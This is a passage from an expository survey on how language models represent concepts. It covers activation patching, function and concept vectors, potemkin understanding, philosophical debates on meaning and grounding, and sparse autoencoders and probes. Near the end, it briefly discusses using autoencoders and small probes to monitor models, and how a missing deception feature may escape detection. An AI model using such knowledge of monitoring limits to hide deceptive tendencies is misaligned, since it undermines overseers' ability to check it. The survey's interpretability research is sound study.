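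The last test checked whether the differences between concepts stay the same when the examples change. Suppose the model has to name the moon. The researchers would take the difference between the vectors for "raisin" and "moon" under another set of examples, rotate it to fit the current subspace using a rotation learned from other objects, and add it to the vector for "moon". This kind of change shifted the log-odds by 17.13, which multiplies the odds of the new object over the original by about 27 million. The transferred difference was nearly as effective as one from the same set of examples, so the model can use relations between objects that it computed in another context.

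These results have two limitations. The random subspace is a weak control because it holds on average only 14% of the vector's variation, while the tested subspace was chosen from the directions that vary most. A control with the same amount of variation would be a stronger test. The tested subspace might also partly encode which word to write rather than which object the description fits, because the word follows immediately. Testing it with answers in another language, as in the translation experiments, would help separate the two.

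### How the subspace forms

Xu and colleagues patched the output of each attention head in turn to find out which heads build the subspace. The heads that passed on information from the examples were mostly in layers 17 to 40. Before about layer 38, they attended mainly to the examples, including their descriptions, arrows and words. Their outputs were larger within the subspace, and better aligned with it, than those of other heads. From around layer 40, attention moved to the description of the object the model had to name. In the last two layers, the important heads attended mainly to the final arrow.

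The model therefore seems to use the examples to set up the subspace, then places the new object in it. In the examples, the descriptions mattered more than the words, perhaps because the descriptions help the model interpret the new one.

The same pattern appeared when Llama-3.1 70B had to give antonyms, capitals, the countries of landmarks or the locations of national parks. It was weaker in smaller models, and in Qwen2.5 3B, random subspaces often did as well as the shared one. Xu and colleagues suggest that small models spread the information more widely. But the shared subspace in Qwen2.5 3B has 1,537 of the 2,048 dimensions. A random subspace of that size also contains about three quarters of the vector's variation, so the comparison was very unlikely to show a large difference.

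### Relations in three prompt formats

*Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) varied the format of the prompt, which all the tests above kept the same. It treats a concept as a relation between words and covers seven relations: antonym, synonym, category, cause and effect, translation, past tense and plural. Each relation appeared in three formats, as open questions in English, open questions in French or Spanish, and multiple-choice questions in English. The models were Llama 3.1 (8B and 70B) and Qwen 2.5 (7B and 72B), tested with 50 prompts for each combination of relation and format.

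The researchers selected attention heads in two ways, one of which was activation patching. A prompt such as "House → Cold, Eagle → Small, Clean → ?" has no consistent relation, so the model is unlikely to answer "Dirty". They replaced a head's output with its average output on proper antonym prompts and measured how much this raised the probability of the correct antonym. A function vector is the sum of the outputs of the heads with the largest effects. In the experiments on concept heads, this kind of vector could change the output language.

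The other method, representational similarity analysis, compared each head's outputs on every pair of prompts to test whether they were more similar when the two prompts shared a relation, whatever their format. A concept vector is the sum of the outputs of the heads that did best on this test.

The two methods picked almost entirely different heads, though from similar layers. In Llama 3.1 70B, the two lists shared none of their top 20 heads and only six of their top 100. The lists overlapped more in the smaller models, with 28 of the top 100 in Llama 3.1 8B and 39 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

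Function vectors grouped mainly by question format. In Llama 3.1 70B, function vectors from the same type of question had an average cosine similarity of 0.90, while vectors for the same relation were nearly at right angles between open and multiple-choice questions. Concept vectors grouped mainly by relation but kept some trace of the format, with an average similarity of 0.55 within a type of question.

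### From "salty" to "sweet"

Opiełka and colleagues then used both kinds of vector for steering. Their prompts gave three English antonym pairs, then two translations from English to French, and finally a new word. When the new word was "salty", Llama 3.1 70B favored the translation, with a probability of 49% for "sa", the beginning of the French word, and 2% for the antonym "sweet".

The researchers added an antonym vector taken from prompts in one of the three formats. These are the tokens whose probability rose most, with the rise in percentage points:

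| Format the vector came from | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open questions in English | "sweet" +56, "fresh" +16 | "sweet" +49, "fresh" +8 |
| Open questions in French | "su" +31, "dou" +27 | "sweet" +54, "fresh" +9 |
| Multiple choice in English | opening bracket +53, "A" +1 | "sweet" +35, "fresh" +12 |

The function vector from English open questions had the largest effect on "sweet". The one from French prompts also made the model give an opposite, but in French: it produced "su" and "dou", which begin "sucré" and "doux". The one from multiple-choice prompts made the model open a bracket, as it would before choosing option (a) or (b). The concept vector made the model favour "sweet" every time.

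Function vectors from Spanish prompts also made French translations more likely, so the function vector's pull towards French was partly a general signal for a foreign language. Concept vectors had little such pull. On a Spanish prompt, antonym concept vectors from English made the model give the Spanish antonym, such as "muerto" ("dead") for "vivo" ("alive"). The concept vector strengthened the antonym relation, while the rest of the prompt determined the language.

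But concept vectors had almost no effect when the prompt contained no examples of the relation. Apparently they can strengthen a relation that the prompt already suggests, but not introduce one. The heads they come from also had no measurable role in ordinary answers. The researchers repeated the patching between formats, for example from multiple-choice prompts into open questions. In all six combinations, the five heads with the strongest effect included none of the top concept-vector heads.

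Opiełka and colleagues suggest that the concept heads may detect the relation while the function heads carry it out, or that the concept heads may be a backup that matters only when the usual route fails. Disabling both sets of heads together could help decide between these explanations. They also chose heads that represent all seven relations, so they could have missed a head that represents only antonyms but does so in every format.

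### An abstract subspace and format-bound heads

In one study, an abstract representation drives the model's answer, while in the other, the most abstract heads hardly affect it. The results are compatible because the researchers studied different things.

The reverse dictionary mainly tests which object the model names, while function and concept vectors represent which relation it applies. Xu and colleagues also included relations such as antonyms, but they always used everything in a large subspace, regardless of which part of the model produced it. Opiełka and colleagues steered with the outputs of at most five heads. The subspace Xu and colleagues used has 1,180 dimensions, so it could hold outputs from both kinds of head.

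Xu and colleagues also tested sameness differently, changing the examples but keeping the task and the layout. Their subspace could therefore contain information about the format and still pass the test. A function vector might pass too. When they enlarged the subspace to 2,048 dimensions, patching recovered more of the answer, but the arrangement was less consistent across sets of examples. So even within one format, the model seems to use some information that depends on the context.

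Function vectors also carry more than format. When Opiełka and colleagues patched single heads from multiple-choice prompts into open English questions, the most effective head raised the probability of the right answer by 0.23. Later layers must therefore have been able to use something in it, even though whole function vectors from the two formats are nearly at right angles. Cosine similarity between whole vectors can miss a small shared part, as the analogies with the concept lens also showed.

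Together, the two studies show that language models form abstract structure and that changing this structure can change what they write. But the parts that contribute most to producing an answer are not always the most abstract. Finding the subspace with open questions and then patching it into multiple-choice prompts would connect the results more directly, but neither group did this.

### Defining a concept and misapplying it

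If the parts of a model that produce answers depend on the format, the model might apply one concept differently from task to task. In behavioural tests, this happens often. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, then wrote lines that didn't follow it. When asked, it recognised that the lines didn't rhyme.

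"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" treats a concept as a set of rules that decides what counts as an instance, such as the rules for a haiku. It argues that an exam can test people with a few questions because people misunderstand things in predictable ways. For example, someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way. If a model can misunderstand a concept in ways that no person would, it may pass the exam without having the concept. The paper calls this potemkin understanding, after Potemkin's fake villages.

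Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After a correct definition, they failed 40% of the time when asked to produce an example under given constraints, and 40% when asked to edit one. When judging whether something was an example, the models were wrong about 28% of the time. The researchers report this as 0.55 because they doubled the error rate so that 1 would mean guessing.

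The argument assumes that people who can define a concept can also use it. That is doubtful, since students can memorise a definition without knowing how to apply it, and the researchers didn't give the tasks to people. They also considered stricter tests, which required a model to classify several examples correctly as well before it counted as having the concept. Later answers were only modestly better under these tests. So the models apply concepts unreliably, but the study doesn't show how much less reliably than people.

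A further test checks whether a model's responses agree with each other, so it needs no comparison with people. The researchers asked a model for an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked it in a separate conversation whether the result was an example. The two responses conflicted about 32% of the time for GPT-4o and about 30% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Models trained to reason before answering were more consistent, with conflicts about 2% of the time for both o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. But a model can use a concept consistently but incorrectly, and DeepSeek-R1 was no better overall at applying concepts than DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't reason in this way.

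### Do newer models still do this?

Models do use them, though this depends heavily on the task. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) had ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, judge their own output on 491 concepts such as Bayes' rule. They scored agreement between output and judgment on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. GPT-5.2 scored 0.86 when it had to give a valid example of a concept and later check it. It scored 0.13, which is not clearly better than chance, when it had to rewrite a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became correct and then answer the new question. The low score may reflect trouble with rewriting questions more than a poor grasp of the concept.

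Mancoridis and Hitzig also found that the more consistent models repeated more medical mistakes from a set that doctors had confirmed. With only ten models, this is weak evidence that consistency does harm, but a good reason not to treat a model's consistency as a sign that it is right.

Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, looked at newly learned concepts. They used puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, in which a solver has to work out from a few examples how one coloured grid turns into another. The concept is the rule for a puzzle. Besides applying the rule to a new grid, models had to use it in five other ways:

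- write a program that carries it out;
- judge whether five pairs of grids follow it;
- make up a new pair;
- repair a faulty pair;
- work backwards from an output grid to a possible input.

The five models, which included GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, solved 63% to 89% of 400 puzzles in the usual way. They passed all five other tests on only 21% to 58% of them. On 50 new puzzles that the researchers made by hand, the figure was 1% to 8%.

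Part of this drop comes from requiring a model to pass all five tests. A model that passed each test 85% of the time, independently of the others, would pass all five only 44% of the time. Some of the drop is also chance variation. In two runs, GPT-5.4 passed all the tests on 185 and 188 puzzles, but only 146 of those puzzles were the same. The researchers also mostly used low settings for reasoning effort. The models were still inconsistent, though, since they often contradicted a rule that they had already written correctly as a program.

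Mancoridis and colleagues conclude from such failures that models contain conflicting representations of the same idea. The findings on function vectors suggest that a model may instead have one adequate representation of a rhyme scheme, which it uses to explain the scheme or to judge a poem, while the parts that write the poem respond to something else. The behavioural tests can't distinguish these explanations because they measure only answers. One could compare the model's vectors while it defines the scheme with those while it writes a faulty poem, then patch the relevant subspace from the definition into the writing. If the poem then rhymed, the model would have had the concept but failed to use it.

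## Can vectors learned from text alone have meaning?

Even if a model had a single representation for coconuts, used it in every task and never contradicted itself, researchers would still disagree about whether that representation was about coconuts or was only a pattern that people interpret that way. In this debate, a concept is a representation that has meaning whether or not anyone interprets it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), one of several surveys of the dispute, cites a 2022 poll in which about half of language-processing researchers agreed that a model trained on text alone could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

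### The octopus argument

The best-known argument that vectors learned from text alone cannot have meaning comes from Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*. They use "form" for anything observable in language, such as marks on a page or sounds. They define meaning as a relation between form and something outside language, namely what a speaker intends to communicate. They treat this relation as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is an intent. Understanding e, for them, means working out i.

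In their thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and exchange messages through an underwater cable. An octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns and learns to predict B's replies. Then it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. It handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult, the octopus can only send something B used to say, such as "Cool idea, great job!" When a bear chases A and she asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus cannot help because it does not know what the words refer to.

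The argument has three premises:

- Meaning links language to something outside language.
- The learner receives only form.
- Form doesn't contain enough information to learn the link.

If all three are true, more text won't help, and neither will a cleverer learner.

Bender and Koller also predicted that the answers of a learner trained only on text would reveal its lack of understanding, but this prediction has held up poorly. When they described the bear to GPT-2, it answered, "You're not going to get away with this!" A few years later, in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) noted that language models often gave plausible answers to questions like how to build a coconut catapult.

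Good answers from a model don't refute Bender and Koller's argument, though. They suggest that if a system learned to translate accurately from separate texts in two languages, without seeing any translations, this would show that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. If they can reinterpret every success this way, the argument rests entirely on its premises.

Bender and Koller also limit their argument to systems that learn purely by predicting text, a narrower scope than people often assume. They accept that a model could learn some meaning from photos paired with text, or even from code that includes tests, since a test specifies what a program should do with a given input. Today's assistants also learn from human ratings, and many learn from images, so the second premise isn't true of them.

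### Meaning as a role among concepts

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reject the first premise. People understand "perpetual motion machine" although no such machine could exist. They also understand "postage stamp", but a stamp could be made of glass, be too small to see or, in a society of intelligent ants, be a pheromone. Nobody who knows the term has considered all these possibilities, so knowing it can't consist in knowing what it refers to. Instead, people know roughly that you pay for a stamp and attach it to a letter so that someone will deliver the letter.

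Conceptual role semantics is the theory that a concept's meaning lies in its relations to other concepts. Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as one optional part of a concept's role, important for some concepts and irrelevant for others. On this view, one can't tell from a model's training data whether it has meanings, and must examine how its internal states relate to each other, as representational similarity analysis does.

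They also doubt the third premise. People's concepts shaped the text they wrote, so a learner may be able to infer the relations between those concepts from the text. They compare this to inferring a theory of gravity from the moon's movements.

But most of their evidence concerns similarity. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* points out that conceptual role theory traditionally also requires sensitivity to inferences and to the ways concepts combine. "Hot" and "cold" can have similar vectors because they appear in similar sentences, but someone who understands them also knows that soup can't be both at once. A model that defines a rhyme scheme correctly and then writes lines that break it has only part of the concept's role. This is consistent with Piantadosi and Hill's view that meaning comes in degrees, but similarity alone can't show how much meaning a model's vectors have.

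Other philosophers think that a role within language isn't enough. The theory works best for logical words such as "and", which can be defined by two rules: from A and B separately, infer "A and B", and from "A and B", infer either one. Yet *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that even "and" has no meaning when a language model produces it. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) makes the more moderate objection that a theory of meaning based on inference must also include some contact with the world. A person can see a cat and say "this is a cat", or hear that there is a cat and go to look for it. The octopus can do neither with "coconut". This lack of contact is a serious problem for the meaning of "coconut", but hardly for that of "and" or "prime number".

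### What connects a word to the world

Relations between concepts also do not determine what a word refers to. The philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined a Twin Earth that is just like Earth, except that the liquid in its rivers has a different chemical composition. Before anyone on either planet knows chemistry, people on both draw the same inferences from "water", but the word refers to a different liquid on each planet.

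Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) argue in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* that a word refers to something because of the word's history. Suppose that some ants happen to leave a trail in the sand that looks like the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and that Luke, who is taking a logic class, texts you the same sentence. The ants have said nothing, but Luke has said something false about Peano, since Gödel proved it. That false sentence may be all Luke has ever read about Peano. His word still refers to Peano, but only because he picked it up from a community whose use of the name goes back to the man himself.

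A language model also gets its words from that community. If Luke can refer to Peano without any experience of him or true beliefs about him, then a model's lack of experience can't by itself stop its words from referring. Whether they refer depends on whether the model belongs to the community in the relevant way. Mandelkern and Linzen think its ordinary-looking use of language is evidence that it does, but they don't claim to have settled the question.

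One objection is that a speaker can refer to Peano only by intending to. One reply is that Luke, in using the name "Peano", means to talk about whoever proved the theorem, which would be Gödel, but still refers to Peano. So a speaker doesn't need to intend to refer to Peano in particular. The objection is harder to dismiss if reference requires only a simpler intention, such as to use the name as other people do, because it isn't clear that a model intends anything.

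Even if Mandelkern and Linzen are right that a model's words can refer, Bender and Koller could still be right that the model can't learn from text alone what those words refer to. The octopus's "coconut" might refer to coconuts because A and B used the word that way, but the octopus still couldn't pick one out. This kind of reference also depends on more than the vectors. A model trained on Earth and one trained on Twin Earth could have identical vectors for "water" even though the word refers to a different liquid in each place, and no probe of the vectors could detect that difference.

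Coelho Mollo and Millière require a model's internal representations, as well as its words, to refer to things in the world. They start from a problem that the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad posed in 1990. Someone who knows no Chinese tries to learn it from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, but every definition leads only to more Chinese words. Replacing the words with vectors doesn't solve the problem.

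Researchers use "grounding" for several things, including links from a word to other words, to sensory representations, to stored facts and to what two speakers have agreed on. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that only a link to the thing itself solves Harnad's problem. Connecting the vector for "coconut" to a vector for a picture of one just connects two representations and leaves open what the picture's vector is about. They conclude that a model needs neither images nor a body to be grounded, and that having them isn't enough.

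They think the right causal history would be enough, and that models trained on human feedback can have it. Beckmann and Queloz summarise a later version of the argument. A heart has the function of pumping blood because evolution favoured hearts that did so. Training also selects internal states for their effects, so a state can acquire the function of representing coconuts. If a mango then activated that state, the activation would be a mistake.

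Human feedback could help link a model to the world because a person can mark an answer down for being false, while next-token prediction rewards matching the text whether or not it is true. But this link extends only as far as the raters check the facts. If they reward whatever sounds right, the model learns to produce answers of that kind. A model might therefore have grounded representations of everyday things that raters know well and ungrounded ones of obscure proteins.

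### How context would fix meaning

Grindrod (2026), in *Transformers, Contextualism, and Polysemy*, assumes that a transformer's vectors capture meanings and asks what theory of meaning the transformer's design would then amount to. Philosophers disagree about how much context contributes to what a sentence says. For example, "The leaves are green", said of brown leaves painted green, may be true if the speaker is choosing props for a photograph and false if the speaker is identifying a plant. Contextualists hold that context can change what any word contributes in this way. Radical contextualists add that a word's stored meaning is never the right kind of thing to be part of what a sentence says. Minimalists hold that words, and the sentences built from them, have literal meanings that stay the same across contexts.

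Grindrod places transformers between these positions. The static embedding serves as a word's stored meaning, and the layers modify it in every context, which is close to contextualism. But the static and contextual embeddings are vectors of the same length, and static embeddings already carry a lot of meaning. In BERT, the nearest neighbours of "horse" include "dog", "cattle" and "cow". Grindrod therefore argues, against radical contextualism, that the stored meaning is the same kind of thing as the meaning in context. However, a transformer has no obvious place for a fixed sentence meaning, since the vectors for "Birds fly" change when another sentence comes before it.

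A transformer also represents a word's unrelated meanings as variations on one core meaning. The neighbours of BERT's static vector for "rock" include "stone" and "boulder" but also "pop" and "punk", so the vector lies somewhere between the geological and musical meanings. A shared core would be natural for "book", which can mean an object or its contents, but Grindrod finds it odd for unrelated meanings like those of "rock".

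The comparison with human theories is weaker where it depends on the format of the vectors. Late-layer vectors have the same length as static ones, but they mostly carry information about the next token. A word that the tokenizer splits has no static embedding, so the model must assemble its "stored" meaning in the early layers. Grindrod also assumes that the vectors capture meanings, so the account can't answer Bender and Koller.

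### Do features replace the network of words?

Holism is the view that a word's meaning depends on its relations to many or all other words in the language. Grindrod and colleagues argue that language models embody holism, because a vector's position matters only in relation to other vectors. The philosophers Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore had objected that holists have no way to say when two different networks give a word similar meanings. Grindrod and colleagues answer that the word's meanings are similar to the extent that it has the same nearest neighbours in both networks.

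Sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a vector as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary, suggest that a word's meaning might instead come from the features in its vector, regardless of which other vectors are nearby. "King" might be the sum of features such as *masculine*, *royal* and *leader*. In "Edith got a toy lion for her birthday", the layers might remove *ferocious* from "lion" and add *cuddly*.

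Grindrod (2026) argues in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* that features aren't parts of a vector's meaning just because the vector can be rebuilt from them. If you printed every English word on its own sheet of paper and cut each sheet into ten columns, you could rebuild many words by recombining the columns, even though the columns have no meaning.

The features don't look much like parts of meanings either. Grindrod examines "growing" in a sentence from *Moby Dick*, using a small model in which only four features contributed noticeably to the word. The strongest responded to "grow" and its forms. The others responded to words ending in "-ing", to words that tend to precede "me" or "myself", and to verbs about the body. Nearly all of the word's meaning was in a feature for the word itself, so the features hadn't broken it down into anything simpler. The pressure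 to use few features can also produce strange ones, such as a feature for women's names other than "Lily" when "Lily" has its own.

Grindrod concludes that holism can be kept by adding features to the network alongside words. This requires the features to be countable. There is always another direction between any two in the vector space, and if each were a feature, the network would have infinitely many members. Grindrod answers that most of these directions mean nothing. For example, nobody would expect a meaningful feature halfway between the one for salt and the one for air conditioning.

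The case against meanings built from features is stronger than the case for holism. Features with similar meanings tend to lie close together, but this doesn't show that they get their meanings from being close. A feature for the Golden Gate Bridge may lie near those for other landmarks because similar texts activate them all. Grindrod also notes that researchers label features one at a time, by looking at the text that activates each, which fits the opposite view that each feature has its meaning independently.

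### Three kinds of understanding

According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models*, Ellie Pavlick suggests that researchers should settle such questions by studying models' representations rather than through thought experiments alone. Beckmann and Queloz take this approach. They treat understanding as a grasp of connections and divide it into three tiers, each with its own kind of evidence.

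| Tier | What the model connects | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | Different descriptions of the same thing | A feature that responds to all of them and to little else, and affects the output |
| State of the world | Things and the facts about them, including facts that change | An internal record that matches the situation and changes the answers when researchers edit it |
| Principled | Many facts that follow from one rule | A mechanism that computes the rule and works on new cases |

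Their main example of conceptual understanding is the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude. They use Othello-GPT as their example for the state of the world. Li and colleagues trained this small model on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Players turn over their opponent's discs by trapping them between their own, so one move can change much of the board. The training data included neither the board nor the rules, but the model learned to produce legal moves, even in a large family of games withheld from its training.

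Nanda and colleagues later found that linear probes could read nearly the whole board from the model's vectors if they classified pieces as "mine" or "yours" rather than "black" or "white". When either group of researchers edited the board in the vectors, the model produced moves that were legal only on the edited board. The model had therefore learned about the board from the moves alone and used that information to produce its own moves.

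Othello-GPT counts against the idea that form contains too little information about whatever produced it. But the model learned only the board's structure. The same lists of moves could have come from people turning over coins on a tiled floor, and the resulting model would have been identical. Othello-GPT therefore supports Piantadosi and Hill's claim that a learner can recover relations from text, but it doesn't show that the model's vectors are about discs.

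For principled understanding, Beckmann and Queloz describe a one-layer transformer that Nanda and colleagues trained to add numbers modulo 113. This is like adding hours on a clock, but with 113 numbers on the dial, so that 55 + 71 = 126 becomes 13. The model first memorised its training examples. After about 10,000 passes through them, it began to answer new ones correctly too. It had learned to treat each number as a rotation around a circle and to score every possible answer c by

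score(c) = sum over k of cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113),

where a and b are the numbers to add and k is the number of times the dial wraps around the circle. For 55 + 71, the answer 13 gives a cosine of 1 for every k. With k = 1 alone, the answer 12 would score 0.998, which is almost as high. A larger k separates neighbouring answers (with k = 20, the answer 12 would score only 0.44) but creates false peaks elsewhere, so the model combined five values of k.

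The researchers disabled this mechanism, and then everything except it, which let them track how it replaced memorisation. The results are good evidence that the model had learned a rule. Conceptual role semantics is also most convincing in cases like this, because a number modulo 113 is little more than its relations to the other 112.

A model may have such a mechanism and still not rely on it. Beckmann and Queloz describe language models as a "motley mix" of mechanisms that work in parallel, from memorised answers and shortcuts to general rules. In tests of logical arguments, for example, researchers found a mechanism that handled logical form correctly, but other mechanisms that responded to plausibility could override it. The models were then less likely to accept a valid argument if it made an implausible claim, such as that some apples are institutions.

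### What a second representation would inherit

If contextual embeddings lack grounding because they are learned from text alone, a separate concept representation trained on the same text will lack it too. Two worlds that would have produced the same text, such as Earth and Twin Earth before either had chemistry, would also produce the same concept representation. A separate set of concepts might improve the octopus's replies, but it wouldn't enable the octopus to recognize a coconut.

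Answering the complaint requires new input, not just more processing of the same text. That input could be images, actions whose results the model can observe, or feedback from people who check its answers against the world. If Coelho Mollo and Millière are right, images help only if training also selects representations because they track the things pictured. All of these inputs could be used to train the ordinary vectors, without a separate concept representation. And if Mandelkern and Linzen are right that words can inherit their reference from text, the complaint gives no reason to add a separate representation.

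The best reply is that a separate representation could make grounding easier to add. Piantadosi and Hill cite work by Patel and Pavlick in which language models needed only a few grounded examples to match the relations they had learned from text to the real ones. If text already supplies most of the structure, it only has to be connected to the world at a few points. A model that shared one representation of COCONUT across all languages might need only one labelled picture to connect every word for it to the fruit, whereas an ordinary model might link the picture partly to the English spelling.

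However, ordinary vectors already share much of a concept across languages, and Patel and Pavlick's result didn't depend on a separate concept representation. Researchers could test whether one helps by giving the same few labelled pictures to models with and without it, then comparing how well each recognises the objects when their names are in other languages.

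## Can the concepts be read out of the network or named inside it?

Someone who wants to check or correct a model has to find the relevant concept inside it, know what it stands for and be able to change it. In these proposals, a concept is therefore a unit with a describable meaning and a value that a person can read and set. Researchers use sparse autoencoders and probes to look for such units in a trained model. Concept bottlenecks build these units into the model, usually with names that people choose before training.

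### Why concepts are hard to find

A vector with 4,096 entries has room for only 4,096 directions at right angles to each other, but a language model distinguishes far more concepts. It can fit more in by using directions that overlap slightly, which does little harm as long as few of the concepts occur together. Researchers call this superposition. But measuring one concept then also picks up traces of others. Suppose a subspace with two dimensions, one for waterside things and one for money, also holds the concept of flood insurance along the direction (0.8, 0.6). A text about flood insurance with the vector (1.6, 1.2) then scores 1.6 for waterside things, as a text about a riverbank might.

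Some concepts don't fit along one direction. *The Concept Allocation Zone* (Henry, 2026) cites work by Engels and colleagues in which models represent concepts of time in a circle. Concepts also form over several layers, so there is no single place to look for them. Next-token prediction never requires a model to label its directions, so people have to work out afterwards what each one stands for.

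### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites a model's vectors as a sum of a few features, the entries in a large learned dictionary. Given a vector x, it first computes an activation for every feature:

f = ReLU(Wx + b)

W and b are learned parameters, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The autoencoder then rebuilds the vector as

x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ + c,

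where each d is a dictionary entry of length 1 and c is a learned constant. Training minimises

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ).

The first term is the error in rebuilding the vector. The second penalises activations, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The training data needs no labels.

In this example, the flood insurance vector is (1.6, 1.2), with λ = 0.1 and c = 0. The dictionary contains waterside (1, 0), money (0, 1) and flood insurance (0.8, 0.6).

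| How the vector is rebuilt | Error | Penalty | L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 × waterside + 1.2 × money | 0 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| 2 × flood insurance | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1.95 × flood insurance | 0.0025 | 0.195 | 0.1975 |

The first two ways both rebuild the vector perfectly, but the one that uses a single feature has a lower penalty. The last row has the lowest loss, although its activation is slightly too small. To avoid this shrinkage, some newer autoencoders drop the penalty and keep only the k largest activations. A person or a language model then labels each feature from the texts that activate it most.

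In 2024, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic applied the method to a large model, Claude 3 Sonnet. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, they trained dictionaries of up to 34 million features on vectors from the middle of the model. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and together they accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the vectors. The Golden Gate Bridge feature came from this work, as did features for code errors and deception. The same year, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a set of dictionaries for every layer of two open models, which made it much easier for other groups to test the method.

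The dictionaries miss something systematic in the vectors. Henry cites another finding by Engels and colleagues, that a linear formula could predict about half of the error vector (the part the dictionaries miss), and more than 90% of its length, from the original vector, which wouldn't be possible if the errors were random.

### Comparisons with probes and prompting

If features correspond to concepts, they should make good classifiers, particularly when labelled examples are scarce. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) tested this on more than a hundred classification tasks, including versions with few examples or with wrong labels. Probes on autoencoder features beat probes on the model's ordinary vectors on some tasks, but not consistently.

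Autoencoders did poorly at control as well. *AxBench* (Wu et al., 2025) compared ways to make two Gemma 2 models write about chosen concepts. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked better than every steering method, and steering with autoencoder features was not competitive. The difference between average vectors, which researchers also use for steering, detected concepts better than the autoencoders did.

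These comparisons suit the simpler methods because someone has already chosen the concept and collected examples of it. An autoencoder might reveal a concept that nobody thought to test for, such as a tendency to deceive in some unexpected situation. This is the better reason to use one, but it holds only if the features are the model's own concepts rather than products of how the autoencoder learned.

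### Do the features belong to the model?

The features found depend on the size of the dictionary. In a study of a one-layer model, Bricken and colleagues (2023) found one feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. When they trained a larger dictionary, they found three, each for a different kind of base64 text. The method does not determine when this splitting should stop.

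The loss function also favours separate features for common combinations, even when features for the parts would be enough. In the example above, a dictionary without the flood insurance entry can rebuild the vector perfectly from waterside and money, with a loss of 0.28. Adding the entry lowers the loss to 0.20, so a dictionary with room for it will tend to include it if the combination is common enough. In *Sparse autoencoders do not find canonical units of analysis* (2025), Leask and colleagues found that a feature for Einstein could be broken down into features for scientists, Germany and famous people. Whether Einstein counts as one concept or three therefore depends partly on a number the researcher chose.

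The features an autoencoder finds also depend on its random starting values. Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same vectors from Llama 3 8B, changing only those values. Two dictionaries of about 131,000 features each shared only around 30% of their features. Two dictionaries can rebuild vectors equally well with different features, so an inspector who finds no deception feature in one dictionary can't conclude that the model has no concept of deception.

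*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) compared fully trained autoencoders with ones in which some parts were set to random values and frozen during training. In one version, the dictionary entries were random directions, and the autoencoder could learn only when to activate each one. The best single feature of a partly frozen autoencoder detected concepts such as sentiment about as well as the best feature of a fully trained one. Partly frozen autoencoders also matched fully trained ones on RAVEL, a benchmark that tests whether one fact about a thing, such as a city's country, can be changed without changing its other facts.

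Random directions can produce successful edits because a large dictionary contains so many of them that some will lie near a useful one. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that training the dictionary has discovered the model's own units, though this doesn't show that trained features are meaningless. Stronger evidence would be a feature that recurs across training runs, responds to the concept in unfamiliar texts, and affects the output at its normal strength.

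### Probes for concepts chosen in advance

A probe for a known concept needs much less training data than an autoencoder. Abdelwahab and colleagues propose using many small probes to monitor a model while it runs. They argue that autoencoders need more than a billion training examples for each model, and that people can't choose which concepts an autoencoder learns. Their method needs one set of labelled examples per concept, which researchers can reuse on any model. The sets for their four concepts, which include ambition, each contain about 8,300 to 15,400 examples.

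GPT-4o made the matching pairs of passages by rewriting sentences from old books. In one pair for ambition, a character announces a plan to reach a million followers this year, while the other character only needs the followers to see something. GPT-4o then labeled all the results using a separate prompt, and the researchers kept only pairs with opposite labels. They refined this prompt until GPT-4o's labels matched people's on more than 90% of at least 360 examples.

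The probes work even with few parameters. Here is the accuracy for ambition in Llama-3-8B after reducing the vectors to their main directions of variation:

| Layer | 20 parameters | 40 parameters | 80 parameters | All 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 75% | 82% | 81% |
| 15 | 74% | 78% | 80% | 91% |
| 32 | 73% | 84% | 88% | 92% |

Abdelwahab and colleagues emphasise that 80 parameters are nearly enough, which is true in the first and last layers. In layer 15, however, using the whole vector cuts the error rate from 20% to 9%, so a lot of the information about ambition in that layer lies outside the main directions.

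Another of their results makes these accuracies less impressive. A probe on the average of the static embeddings, which ignores word order and context, reached 87% for ambition. Apparently, it can get most of the answers from words like "aim" and "reach". The deeper layers improve on this by only a few points, so the test provides little evidence about whether the model has inferred ambition from what a character does.

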